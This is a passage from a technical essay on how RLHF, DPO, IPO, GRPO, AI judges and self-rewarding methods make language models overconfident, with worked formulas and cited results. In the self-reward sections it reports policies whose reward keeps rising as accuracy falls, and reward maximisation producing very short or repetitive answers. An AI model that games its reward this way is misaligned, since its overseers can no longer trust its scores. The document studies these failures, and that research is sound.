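Best-of-n also discards an evaluator's uncertainty. Suppose a policy writes A or B with equal probability and the evaluator scores A higher. With four samples, best-of-n returns A unless all four are B, which happens one time in 16, so it returns A about 94% of the time. This is true whether the evaluator gives A a 51% or a 99% chance of being preferred. A policy trained to imitate the selected responses would learn to write A about 94% of the time.

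GRPO, which reinforces responses that score above their group's average, usually rescales the scores first:

advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Four responses with scores of 1, 2, 3 and 6 have advantages of −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. Doubling the scores doubles both their distances from the mean and their standard deviation, so the advantages stay the same. With only two responses, the advantages are +1 and −1 however small the gap between the scores, so an evaluator that gives response A 60% pushes the policy as hard as one that gives it 90%.

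This cancellation happens only if developers apply the KL penalty separately, after the division, as GRPO normally does. If they subtract the penalty from the score first, doubling the score gives it more weight relative to the penalty.

Xie and colleagues, whose experiments showed that GRPO left an overconfident model overconfident, argue that repeated updates give exponentially more probability to responses with even slight advantages, until the policy is nearly certain. The objective they analyse limits the size of each update but has no KL penalty for moving away from the reference model. A strong enough penalty would stop the policy before it became nearly certain. Their argument requires only that the evaluator consistently rank one response slightly higher, so it applies even when the evaluator is not overconfident.

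Evaluator errors do not cancel when they differ between responses to the same prompt. Suppose a careful response should score 1.0 and an assertive one 0.8, but the evaluator adds 0.5 to every assertive response. The assertive response then scores 1.3, so best-of-n selects it and GRPO gives it the higher advantage. Changing β cannot restore the correct order.

| Error in the scores | KL-penalised optimum | Best-of-n | GRPO |
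|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the same amount to every response to a prompt | no effect | no effect | no effect |
| Multiplies all scores by one factor | same as changing β | no effect | no effect |
| Multiplies scores by a factor that differs between prompts | changes the policy | no effect | no effect |
| Differs between responses to the same prompt | changes the policy | matters if it changes the order | changes the policy |

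An evaluator's ECE alone does not show whether it will mislead the policy. An evaluator with a very high ECE can do no harm, and one with a small average error can mislead the policy under every method if that error falls on one kind of response.

### DPO and the single hard label

DPO has no separate reward model that could soften the labels. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula for the optimal policy to express the score in terms of the policy:

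r(x, y) = β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x)

They then put this expression into the reward model's loss. Z(x) is the same for both responses and cancels, leaving a loss that developers can minimise by adjusting the policy itself:

loss = −log σ(β · h), where h = log( π(chosen) / π(rejected) ) − log( π_ref(chosen) / π_ref(rejected) )

Here h is how much training has raised the log-odds of the chosen response over the rejected one. If many people label the same pair and 60% choose response A, the loss is lowest when the log-odds of A have risen by ln(1.5)/β, just as in RLHF with a calibrated reward model.

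But a dataset usually has one hard label for each pair, which amounts to a preference of 100%. Like the reward model's loss, the DPO loss then keeps falling as the gap grows. With β = 0.1, even a one-point lead corresponds to h = 10, so training has multiplied the odds by about 22,000. Rafailov and colleagues show that DPO weights each pair by σ(−βh), so the push gets weaker as the gap grows. The weight falls from 0.27 at h = 10 to 0.02 at h = 40 but never reaches zero.

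Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, showed that the KL penalty cannot prevent this. A certain preference requires an infinite difference in reward, which stays infinite when divided by any β, so the optimal policy never gives the rejected response. They also point out that a preference can look certain just because there are few labels. A single label is always unanimous, and if 80% of people prefer A, three labelers will all choose A 51% of the time.

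Fisch, Zayats and colleagues proved a version of this result for a whole dataset in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024). They assumed that no response appears in more than one pair and that the policy can adjust each response's probability independently. Every policy that minimises the DPO loss then has infinite odds for each chosen response over the rejected response in its pair, relative to the reference model. Changing β can affect how fast training approaches this outcome, but not the outcome itself.

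Real policies do not satisfy the second assumption, because raising one response's probability also changes the probabilities of similar responses, so opposing labels on similar pairs limit how far the odds grow. Developers also stop training long before the odds become infinite. Fisch and colleagues reply that the assumptions are more realistic than they look, since datasets usually have only one or a few labels per pair and models have billions of adjustable parameters. The proof is best read as showing that the loss does not limit the odds, so any limit has to come from the model, the data or the decision to stop training.

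An unlimited ratio need not make the policy more confident in the chosen response, either. Suppose the chosen and rejected responses both start with a probability of 1%, and training lowers the chosen response to 0.1% and the rejected response to one in a billion. With β = 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.22, even though the chosen response is now ten times less likely. Fisch and colleagues prove that the loss can reach its minimum with nearly all the probability on responses that never appeared in the training data. For open-ended text, then, DPO's unlimited ratios should be expected to produce confident rejection of some responses more reliably than confidence in the preferred ones.

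Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that ordinary RLHF suffers less from hard labels because developers regularise the reward model, limiting how closely it fits its data. The reward model therefore learns a finite difference in reward between two responses even when every label is 0 or 1. Fitting the labels less closely helps because the labels imply more certainty than the preferences behind them. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) makes the same point about DPO, which has no separate reward model, and warns that the resulting policies can become deterministic, always giving the same response to a given prompt.

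### Putting a limit on the target

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed a different remedy, identity preference optimisation (IPO). They showed that RLHF and DPO maximise the log-odds of being preferred if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. Log-odds have no upper limit, and maximising them heavily rewards small gains near certainty. Raising the probability of being preferred from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the log-odds, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.31.

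IPO maximises the probability of being preferred instead, which cannot exceed 1. It keeps a KL penalty, whose strength the researchers call τ. *Relative Preference Optimization* gives the loss for one labelled pair, which that paper (2024) writes with β in place of τ:

loss = ( h − 1/(2τ) )²

The loss is lowest when h is exactly 1/(2τ) and rises if h grows further. If several people label the pair and a share p of them choose A, the best value of h for A over B is (p − 0.5)/τ. The table compares this with the target under RLHF and DPO, leaving out the division by β or τ.

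| Share of labels for A | RLHF and DPO: ln(p/(1 − p)) | IPO: p − 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.40 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.49 |
| 100% | infinite | 0.50 |

An evaluator that reports 100% when the true probability is 99% does almost no damage under IPO but unlimited damage under DPO. Errors in the middle of the range still matter under IPO, where reporting 90% instead of 60% multiplies the target by 4, compared with 5.4 under the other methods.

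IPO's limit does not make the policy calibrated. With τ = 0.1 and one hard label, the target for h is 5. If two responses start out equally likely, reaching that target changes their relative probabilities to 99.3% and 0.7%. The target is the same whether 60% or 99% of people would have chosen the same response, because one label does not show how many people would agree with it. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues compared IPO with DPO on simple artificial choice problems. The results support their claim about overfitting but do not show whether a language model's answers become better calibrated.

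Fisch and colleagues instead reintroduced a reward model and used a squared loss to train the policy so that β · h matches the difference between the reward model's scores for the two responses. This keeps DPO's simple training procedure but gives β · h a finite target. A second version trains the policy against the worst case among several plausible reward models. Both performed about as well as earlier methods on unbiased preference data, and the worst-case version in particular did significantly better than DPO and IPO when the data were biased. However, the reward model's calibration matters again, because the policy is trained to match the size of its score differences.

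Clamping labels, which keeps each label's probability away from 0 and 1, also makes DPO's target finite. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) still lists DPO as prone to overfitting, a problem that early papers also described.

### A sharp policy without an overconfident evaluator

A well-calibrated evaluator can also produce a policy that gives the same answer every time. Take a yes-or-no question on which the available evidence makes "yes" 60% likely to be right. Under a correctness-only reward, a policy that answers "yes" with probability q earns on average

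0.6 · q + 0.4 · (1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2 · q

The average is highest when q is 1. Always answering "yes" earns 0.60, while answering "yes" 60% of the time earns only 0.52.

Xiao and colleagues give a similar example with preferences. If 51% of labellers prefer one response and the reward model learns this exactly, a policy trained with no KL penalty gives that response every time.

This sharpening is partly deliberate. Rafailov and colleagues write that a model should be aware of a misconception that half of people hold, but should not present it as true in half of its answers. A model trained to reproduce the mixture of claims in its data therefore has to learn to choose among them when it becomes an assistant.

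The same argument came up in online discussion of the GPT-4 calibration plot. Damien Laird, who writes about forecasting, credits comments by Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop RLHF, with helping to correct his first impression that post-training had made GPT-4 a much worse forecaster. If a model's information makes answer A 80% likely and B 20% likely, a user wants it to answer "A" or "probably A" every time, not to answer "B" in one conversation out of five. The model's probability of giving an answer then no longer estimates the probability that the answer is right. A policy that always answers "yes" can still contain the information that "yes" is right only 60% of the time.

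OpenAI's published figures do not rule this out. Because their ECE counts all four options, a policy that puts all its probability on one of them has an ECE of (1 − accuracy)/2. Such a policy would score the reported 0.074 if it answered 85% of the questions correctly.

But the plot suggests that post-training made the probabilities more extreme without pushing them all to 0 or 1. After post-training, GPT-4 was much better calibrated at confidence levels of 10% to 40% than at 60% to 90%. Multiplying the log-odds between options by a moderate factor could explain this difference, but always choosing the most likely option does not. Four equally likely options stay at 25% each under any such factor. If the true probabilities are instead 40%, 20%, 20% and 20%, a factor of 2.5 raises the first to 65% and lowers the others to about 12%, so the errors are 25 points for the first and about 8 points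 for each of the others.

The KL-penalised optimum can produce this kind of stretching even when β is 1 and both models are calibrated. Suppose the reference model and the evaluator use the same evidence, and each gives "yes" a probability of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. The formula multiplies the two sets of odds, in effect counting the same evidence twice, and gives the policy odds of 16 to 1, or 94%. The earlier example avoided this only because the reference model gave both responses equal probability.

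If sharpening only changes how the policy chooses answers, the policy should still contain information about their accuracy in some other form. This explanation fits the results in which a single temperature repaired calibration, and those in which RLHF models' stated confidence was better calibrated than their sampled answers. Asking the policy whether its answer is correct and reading the probability of "Yes" is less certain to avoid the problem, because "Yes" is also an answer. If training has rewarded the likelier reply to such questions, the probability of "Yes" will be too high as well.

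A token probability of 99% on an answer that is right 60% of the time misleads anyone who uses these probabilities to decide which answers to check, whatever the cause. The cause does matter for choosing a remedy. If the policy is sharp because developers rewarded it for choosing the likelier answer, calibrating the evaluator will not help, but a larger β, a different reward or a correction after training might.

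### Preference collapse

Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for cases in which the trained policy virtually ignores a minority preference. They trace its extreme form to the reference model. Even with a perfect reward model and β = 1, the optimal policy multiplies the evaluator's odds by the reference model's. Suppose the reference model gives response A 95% and B 5%, while 60% of people prefer B. The odds for A become 19 × (0.4/0.6), or about 12.7 to 1, so the policy chooses A 93% of the time. It favours the response that most people like less because the reference model already favoured it so strongly.

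They sampled two responses to each prompt from Llama 2 7B and OPT 1.3B to check how unevenly reference models divide probability between responses. In most pairs, one response had nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward models' preferences were much more even. Length may be part of the reason, since a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and shrinks quickly as the text gets longer. A short response may therefore be far more probable than a long one that expresses the same view with the same confidence.

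Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a term that rewards variety, which makes the optimal policy proportional to exp(r) and independent of the reference model. Used alone, this term damaged the text. For OPT 1.3B, perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, rose from about 7 to 2,344. They then kept the reference model's penalty for improbable responses and applied the new term only to the rest. For Llama 2 7B at β = 1, this version lowered the divergence between the policy's pairwise preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57.

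The experiment measures agreement with the evaluator rather than with the truth, so a policy that perfectly matched an overconfident evaluator would get the best possible score. In the same comparison, the new method agreed more closely with the evaluator but produced less varied outputs. Their entropy, a measure of variety, was 0.79, compared with 1.05 for standard RLHF.

In their later work on restoring calibration, Xiao and colleagues argue that preference collapse leads to overconfidence on exam questions. In their account, a policy trained on preference pairs learns to favour the chosen response more strongly than people do, and this tendency spreads to multiple-choice questions, where the policy puts too much probability on one letter whether or not it is right. The exaggerated preference follows from the formulas above whenever β is below 1 and the responses start out equally probable,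 or when DPO trains on single hard labels. Its spread to exam questions is a hypothesis about how neural networks generalise. Their measurements of one Llama 3.1 model before and after DPO are consistent with this hypothesis, but they did not test whether changing how far the policy's preferences exceed people's affects its confidence on exam questions.

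## AI judges whose labels are too certain

A person comparing two responses usually gives one hard label. An AI judge can instead give a soft label, made from the probabilities it assigns to "A" and "B", which shows how close the choice was. This is an advantage only if those probabilities are well calibrated.

### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, trained an assistant at Anthropic to avoid harmful responses without any human labels for harmfulness. Their judge was a language model that read a conversation, two possible responses and a written principle for choosing the less harmful one. For each pair, they drew one of 16 principles at random and used the judge's probabilities for the two responses, rescaled to sum to 1, as the label. They then fitted a reward model to about 183,000 of these labels and about 135,000 human comparisons for helpfulness.

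The first judge was a base model that chose without writing out its reasoning. Its probabilities were reasonably well calibrated on a set of test comparisons. Training on these probabilities as soft labels worked much better than rounding them to 0 or 1, and the researchers suspected that good calibration was the reason.

The researchers also had the judge reason in writing before choosing, which made large judges more accurate. But the reasoning usually ended by naming the better response, and the judge then gave that response a probability of nearly 100%. To correct this, they clamped the labels to a fixed range. With a range of 20% to 80%, a label of 99% becomes 80%, while a label of 55% doesn't change. This range improved results slightly, and a range of 40% to 60% improved them further. Without clamping, the policy learned to give more extreme responses.

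The reward model's target score difference for a label p is ln(p/(1 − p)), which gives 4.60 for a label of 99%, 1.39 for 80% and 0.41 for 60%. Clamping to 40–60% therefore makes the target about 11 times smaller for a pair that the judge had labelled 99%. Nearly all the labels were close to 0 or 1 before clamping, so nearly all of them become 40% or 60%. The clamped labels still show which response the judge chose, but no longer show how confident it was.

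The researchers trained the reward model on both the clamped comparisons and the human comparisons, which they did not clamp. Clamping therefore reduced the weight of harmlessness relative to helpfulness, and this shift might explain the milder responses just as well as the lower certainty does. If the clamped comparisons had been the only ones, a larger β would have had a similar effect to clamping.

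Written reasoning may not be the only cause of the extreme labels. The judge that reasoned was an RLHF model, while the one that answered immediately was a base model, and preference training tends to make token probabilities more extreme. Bai and colleagues assessed clamping by the quality of the responses. They plotted the judge's calibration but did not measure the trained policy's, so the experiment does not show that overconfident labels produce an overconfident policy.

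### Judges since 2025

Wang, Zhang and Choi confirmed in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) that a judge puts more of its probability on one verdict when it writes out its reasoning first. When GPT-4o chose between two responses from RewardBench, the average standard deviation of its verdict was 0.065 without reasoning and 0.002 with it. For a two-way choice, these correspond to probabilities of roughly 99.6% and over 99.999% for the favoured response. GPT-4o was right on about 90% of pairs without reasoning and 88% with it, so it was far too certain even before it reasoned.

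In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2025) tested 14 judges on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs of responses, one correct and one subtly wrong. They measured confidence in three ways: as a number stated by the judge, as the share of ten repeated verdicts that agreed, and from token probabilities where available. The table gives the ECE for each measure and the accuracy from the stated-confidence test.

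| Judge | Accuracy | ECE: stated | ECE: ten verdicts | ECE: token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 77% | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3 235B | 77% | 0.12 | 0.13 | – |
| o3-mini | 74% | 0.16 | 0.18 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | 0.18 | 0.35 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.45 |

The top three judges are all models trained to reason at length, so reasoning does not always make a judge worse calibrated. Their ECE is better partly because they are more accurate. GPT-4o's ten verdicts on each pair agreed about 97% of the time on average, although it was right on only half the pairs. The prompt asked for the verdict before the explanation, so written reasoning cannot have caused GPT-4o's overconfidence.

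Four of the 14 judges were right on only 20% to 42% of pairs. Guessing would give 50%, so ignorance alone cannot explain their scores. A systematic bias or a strict scoring rule may have lowered their accuracy, and either would also inflate their ECE, which reached 0.74 for one judge.

Recent judges still make confident errors. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares GPT-6 with JEV, a judge that outputs only a decision and its probabilities. On preference pairs, 25% to 41% of GPT-6's errors had confidence of at least 0.9, compared with 12% to 21% of JEV's. These shares alone do not show how well calibrated GPT-6 is, because calibration also depends on how many of its correct verdicts had confidence that high.

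Soft labels are also becoming harder to obtain. According to *Jagged Judges* (2026), the APIs for many leading models no longer provide token probabilities, partly because competitors could use them to copy the models. Outsiders can rarely check what developers do internally. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed public reports for recent releases from nine model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures.

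### Correcting a judge's confidence

The simplest way to get a soft label from verdicts alone is to ask the same judge several times and use the share of verdicts that favor each answer. This would also have given Bai and colleagues soft labels from a reasoning judge, though the judge would have had to generate several chains of reasoning per pair. But asking a biased judge again mostly reproduces its bias, and in the JudgeBench tests, the share of ten verdicts had a higher ECE than stated confidence for nine of the 14 judges.

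Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) gives a formula for the accuracy of a jury whose errors are correlated. Suppose five judges are each right 80% of the time. A majority vote is right 94% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 82% of the time if the correlation is 0.5. In the correlated case, the judges all agree on 67% of pairs and are right on 91% of those, so labeling every unanimous vote 100% certain would still be overconfident.

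Real juries can do better than this example. Tian and colleagues combined verdicts from many judges by majority vote and got 80% accuracy with an ECE of 0.11. When Qwen3 235B read the other judges' verdicts and explanations before deciding, accuracy rose to 86% and ECE fell to 0.06. DeepSeek R1 alone came close with ten verdicts, at 85% and 0.07. The result also depends heavily on which model combines the verdicts. GPT-4o in the same role had an accuracy of 50% and an ECE of 0.44.

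Another option is to train a probe, a simple linear formula that uses the judge's internal activations to estimate the probability that its verdict is right, as Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) did in *Calibrating LLM Judges*. The probe needs labelled examples but does not change the judge, and running it takes about a tenth of the computation needed to generate ten verdicts. The researchers trained it on data that included human preferences and also tested it on RewardBench, which was not in the training data. The table shows expected calibration error (ECE).

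| Judge | Human preferences: stated | Ten verdicts | Probe | RewardBench: stated | Ten verdicts | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.166 | 0.143 | 0.093 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.145 |
| Llama 70B | 0.121 | 0.223 | 0.047 | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.067 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.194 | 0.065 | 0.077 | 0.027 | 0.035 | 0.106 |

The probe was much better calibrated than stated confidence on human preferences but worse on RewardBench. Most RewardBench pairs are easy, so judges are usually right when their stated confidence is near certainty, while the probe's confidence was too low. The probe transferred well to the harder JudgeBench, where its ECE was lower than that of stated confidence for all three judges. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) also reports that probes are better than a judge's margin between the options at identifying verdicts to discard.

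Developers can also adjust the judge's probabilities afterward, without changing the judge itself. For example, dividing the log-odds by a temperature of 3 turns a label of 99% into 82% and cuts the target score difference from 4.60 to 1.53. This preserves the distinction between more and less confident labels, unlike clamping them to a narrow range.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested whether such a correction carries over from one kind of task to another. Their main test used eight small judges and eight tasks, including mathematics, summaries and code. Before correction, the average Brier score was 0.414, worse than the 0.25 a judge would get by always saying 50%. A two-parameter correction fitted on another task did harm in 34% of cases. Fitting a temperature to 16 labelled examples from the new task reduced this to 9%. They also proved that no method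 can guarantee calibration on a new task without labels from it or assumptions about how it differs from the old one.

All these tests measured the judge. None of them trained a policy on the corrected labels to see whether its own confidence changed.

### When the policy's own votes are the reward

Some training methods have no separate judge and compute the reward from the policy's own agreement or confidence. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a widely used version for questions with short final answers. The policy answers a question 64 times, the most common answer becomes the label, and each response earns 1 if it matches the label and 0 otherwise. Using a hard label even when the vote is nearly tied discards useful information, since *RESTRAIN* (2025) reports that the most common answer's chance of being right fell almost linearly as its number of votes fell.

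Suppose a policy gives a wrong answer 55% of the time and the right answer 45% of the time. Of 64 responses, about 35 will contain the wrong answer, so it will usually win the majority vote. Each wrong response then gets a reward of 1 and each right response gets 0. After GRPO rescales the rewards, they become about +0.9 and −1.1, so the update makes the wrong answer more likely and increases its lead in the next round.

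*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula for the KL-penalised optimum to this process. If training reached the optimum in each round and the new policy became the next reference model, every round would multiply the winning answer's odds by e^(1/β). The table uses β = 1 and assumes the wrong answer wins each vote.

| Round | Wrong answer's share, and average reward | Accuracy |
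|---|---|---|
| Start | 55% | 45% |
| 1 | 77% | 23% |
| 2 | 90% | 10% |
| 3 | 96% | 4% |
| 4 | 99% | 1% |

The reward rises toward its maximum as accuracy falls toward zero. Real updates go only part of the way to each optimum, so the process takes longer. A fixed reference model would stop the process at 77% in this example, but weaker penalties would let it go much further.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, calculated how hard an average update pushes when each vote uses three responses. If an answer has a share p, the push on its log-odds is proportional to

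F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

This is zero at 50%, 0.025 at 55% and highest at 79%, at 0.096. A small lead therefore grows slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again as the policy approaches certainty.

The right answer can still win an early vote by chance. With 64 responses, the wrong answer in the example wins the first vote about 79% of the time, counting half the ties as wins. Sampling more responses would reduce the noise without making the vote more accurate, and with 1,000 responses the wrong answer would win 99.9% of the time. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) formally separates the bias of the policy's true majority from the variation caused by a limited sample.

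### Why accuracy and overconfidence can rise together

The same process helps when the right answer is the policy's most common one. Suppose a policy answers 100 questions with two options each. On every question it gives one option 70% of the time, and that more common option is right on 70 of the questions. Its confidence in its more common answers is therefore perfectly calibrated. A single response is right 70% of the time on those 70 questions and 30% of the time on the other 30, which makes 58% overall.

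If training raises the probability of every favourite to 100%, accuracy rises to 70%. Confidence rises from 70% to 100%, so expected calibration error (ECE) goes from 0 to 0.30. The higher accuracy and the overconfidence both come from always choosing the favourite.

Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 Math 7B on the test questions without the answers. Accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, but fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. In further tests, trained models did better than the majority vote of the model they started from. Training could not have achieved this only by making the model give its initial most common answers more often, so it must also have changed some of the most common answers from wrong to right.

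Other methods reward confidence directly. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, introduced Intuitor, whose only reward is "self-certainty". This measures how far the next-token probabilities are from an even spread over the vocabulary:

self-certainty = −(1/n) Σᵢ (1/V) Σⱼ log(V · pᵢⱼ)

Here n is the number of tokens in the response, V is the vocabulary size, and pᵢⱼ is the probability of token j at position i. With a vocabulary of two tokens, the reward is 0 for a 50/50 split, 0.51 for 90/10, and 1.61 for 99/1. The reward has no upper limit. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5 3B, which they trained on 7,500 math problems.

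| Reward | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Harder mathematics (MATH500) | Code (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% |
| Correct final answer | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% |
| Most common answer | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% |

The policy learned nearly as much mathematics from its own votes or confidence as from correct answers. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reports gains in Qwen, Mistral and Llama models from a related method, RENT, which rewards low entropy. These gains are in accuracy, which can improve while calibration gets worse, as the example above shows.

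Two comparisons give more direct evidence that self-reward increases certainty beyond what correct labels produce. *From the Inside Out* (2026) tracks the share of votes for the most common answer while training Qwen2.5 7B on AIME 2024 problems. That share rose faster and settled higher under TTRL than under training with true answers. He et al. likewise found that voting rewards reduced the policy's entropy faster than true-answer rewards. Neither comparison reports ECE, but both separate the effect of self-reward from that of reinforcement learning in general.

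### When accuracy falls

He et al. trained Qwen3 1.7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems with five kinds of self-generated reward. Each method improved accuracy at first and then reduced it. Under majority voting, the reward kept rising after accuracy had begun to fall. Tuning the training settings delayed the decline, but even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Rewarding a response's total probability led to very short answers, because each extra token lowers that probability, while rewarding low entropy led to repetition.

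They then trained on 25 individual problems, one at a time, with an entropy reward. The model's top answer changed between right and wrong on only three. On the other 22, training made the model more confident in the answer it had initially preferred. But training on problems with mostly wrong answers also corrected the model's answers to two problems it had not trained on, which helps explain how self-reward can raise overall accuracy.

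The outcome also depends on the model and the subject. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that voting and self-certainty rewards both failed for Qwen2.5 1.5B on science. For Llama 3.2 3B on mathematics, accuracy fell under both even as the rewards rose. A mathematics-specialised version of Qwen2.5 stayed stable with voting but collapsed after about 200 steps with self-certainty. This fits the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), which states that entropy rewards help only if the model already gives good solutions a useful amount of probability and is more confident when it is right.

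Wrong majority labels seem to be the main cause of collapse. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) compares training on all majority labels with training on only the correct ones. When the wrong labels were included, accuracy rose at first and then dropped sharply, but it stayed stable without them. The majority labels also became less accurate before the drop, as expected from the feedback process.

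Dataset size matters too. In He and colleagues' tests, training on 128 or fewer problems stayed stable for 600 steps, while training on 512 or more ended in collapse. Ding explains this by the parameters that problems share. The part of the model that affects only one problem receives a small share of the training signal, and this share shrinks as the number of problems grows. A general tendency toward one answer receives signals from all of them. With more problems, each takes longer to settle on its own answer, which gives the shared tendency more time to grow. The collapse begins at about

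N = ln(1/δ) / (λ² · ln(0.096/F))

problems, where δ is the size of the initial random imbalance, λ is the strength of the shared influence, and F is the push at the starting confidence. With δ and λ fixed, a policy whose favourites start at 55% would collapse with a tenth as many problems as one whose favourites start at 70%. Beyond the threshold, the policy gives the same answer to every problem and earns the full reward. In a small Transformer, removing the shared direction prevented the collapse and restoring it brought the collapse back, although the theory predicted the outcome of individual runs poorly.

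A stable run can still leave a policy overconfident. He and colleagues trained a policy on 32 problems for which nearly all the initial majority answers were wrong. After 100 steps, every majority answer was wrong and the policy was approaching unanimity on these problems, yet its accuracy on two other mathematics tests had improved. Those tests alone would not have revealed the severe overconfidence on the training problems.

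Information from outside the vote can break the feedback. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses external tools to check answers, which can overturn a popular wrong answer. In an experiment by He and colleagues, the policy checked its own solutions to a puzzle in which it must combine given numbers to reach a target. The accuracy of this reward dipped around step 200 and then recovered, while the share of correct solutions kept rising. Although the policy was still grading itself, checking whether an expression reaches the target is much easier than finding one, so its checks could expose errors that a vote would have rewarded.

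## Reward models and judges that mark down hedging

Calibrating an evaluator does not remove a preference for unhedged wording. This preference might come from the people who label responses or first appear in the reward model trained on their labels.

### How people treat hedged text

*Relying on the Unreliable* reports how often hedges and emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain" appeared in four public preference datasets. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected responses and 4.47% of chosen ones. Emphatic phrases appeared in 2.95% of rejected responses and 2.72% of chosen ones. In direct comparisons, labellers chose hedged responses 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones. Labellers therefore had a mild bias against hedging but did not favour emphatic phrases. Wording may not fully explain the bias, because writers who hedge may also have weaker answers.

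Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had several models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. Crowdworkers marked the errors, and the researchers checked 300 examples of each error type themselves. The crowdworkers missed factual errors more often in assertive texts than in cautious ones. By the researchers' count, the cautious texts contained fewer factual errors than texts written without a style instruction, probably because they were shorter, but the crowdworkers thought they contained more.

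A separate group's ratings of overall quality had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness. This doesn't show that assertiveness caused the higher ratings. The cautious instruction was to write as if unfamiliar with the topic, and it raised refusals from 3.5% to 24%, so some of the low ratings were probably deserved.

People seem much less sensitive to wording when they can easily check an answer. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), which introduced the EMBER benchmark, includes a small test in which annotators marked answers right or wrong against a reference answer. Their accuracy was 87.3% for plain and emphatic answers and 87.0% for hedged ones. Labellers who compare two long responses usually have no reference answer.

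Hedges also make people less likely to rely on an answer. In an experiment from *Relying on the Unreliable*, 25 participants saw questions about the capitals of little-known countries, each with only the first words of an AI system's reply, and chose whether to rely on the reply or look the answer up later. They relied on emphatic openings 89% of the time, plain ones 86%, "I believe it's" 64% and hedged ones 10%. A plain statement therefore sounds about as confident as an emphatic one. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports excessive reliance in other languages too.

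### Did the reward model enlarge a small bias?

*Relying on the Unreliable* also tested a reward model that the OpenAssistant project had trained on these four datasets. Its average score was 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for emphatic ones and −1.86 for hedged ones. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the 5.89-point gap between plain and hedged statements implies that people would choose the plain one 99.7% of the time. The labellers' preference was closer to an even split, so the reward model appears to have greatly enlarged a small bias.

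But the two measurements cover different kinds of text. The dataset figures describe whole responses, in which a hedge might be one phrase among several paragraphs. The reward model scored fragments such as "I think it's" with no answer after them, and its training data probably contained little text like that. The reward model also scored emphatic openings 3.2 points below plain ones, although participants relied on both about equally. Its scores therefore do not depend simply on how confident a reply sounds to people.

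*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) allows a fairer comparison because it tested the same reward model on complete answers. Each pair contained the same wrong answer, once plain and once hedged. The model favoured the plain version in 61% to 73% of pairs, depending on the benchmark. This is still a stronger preference than the labellers showed, but much weaker than 99.7%. The hedge in this test ("I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is") may also be stronger than a typical hedge in the preference data. The reward model plausibly exaggerates the labellers' preference somewhat, but researchers would have to show people and the model the same pairs to measure by how much.

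RLHF models may favour emphatic phrases over hedges because emphatic wording scores higher. When a prompt asks for an expression of confidence, the model can't give a plain statement and has to choose between the two. *Relying on the Unreliable* found that the base versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 preferred hedges.

### When a penalty on hedging is fair

A good argument for some penalty is that hedging makes a right answer less useful, because most people will not rely on the answer. We can estimate this loss from a second experiment in *Relying on the Unreliable*. Participants gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored nothing for looking it up. The table combines these points with how often people relied on each wording in the first experiment.

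| Answer | User relies on it | Average points |
|---|---|---|
| Right and plain | 86% | +0.86 |
| Right and hedged | 10% | +0.10 |
| Wrong and hedged | 10% | −0.10 |
| Wrong and plain | 86% | −0.86 |

Hedging a right answer costs the user 0.77 points, so an evaluator should score it below the plain version. But hedging a wrong answer saves the user 0.77 points. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the advantage of stating it plainly is

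0.77 · (2p − 1)

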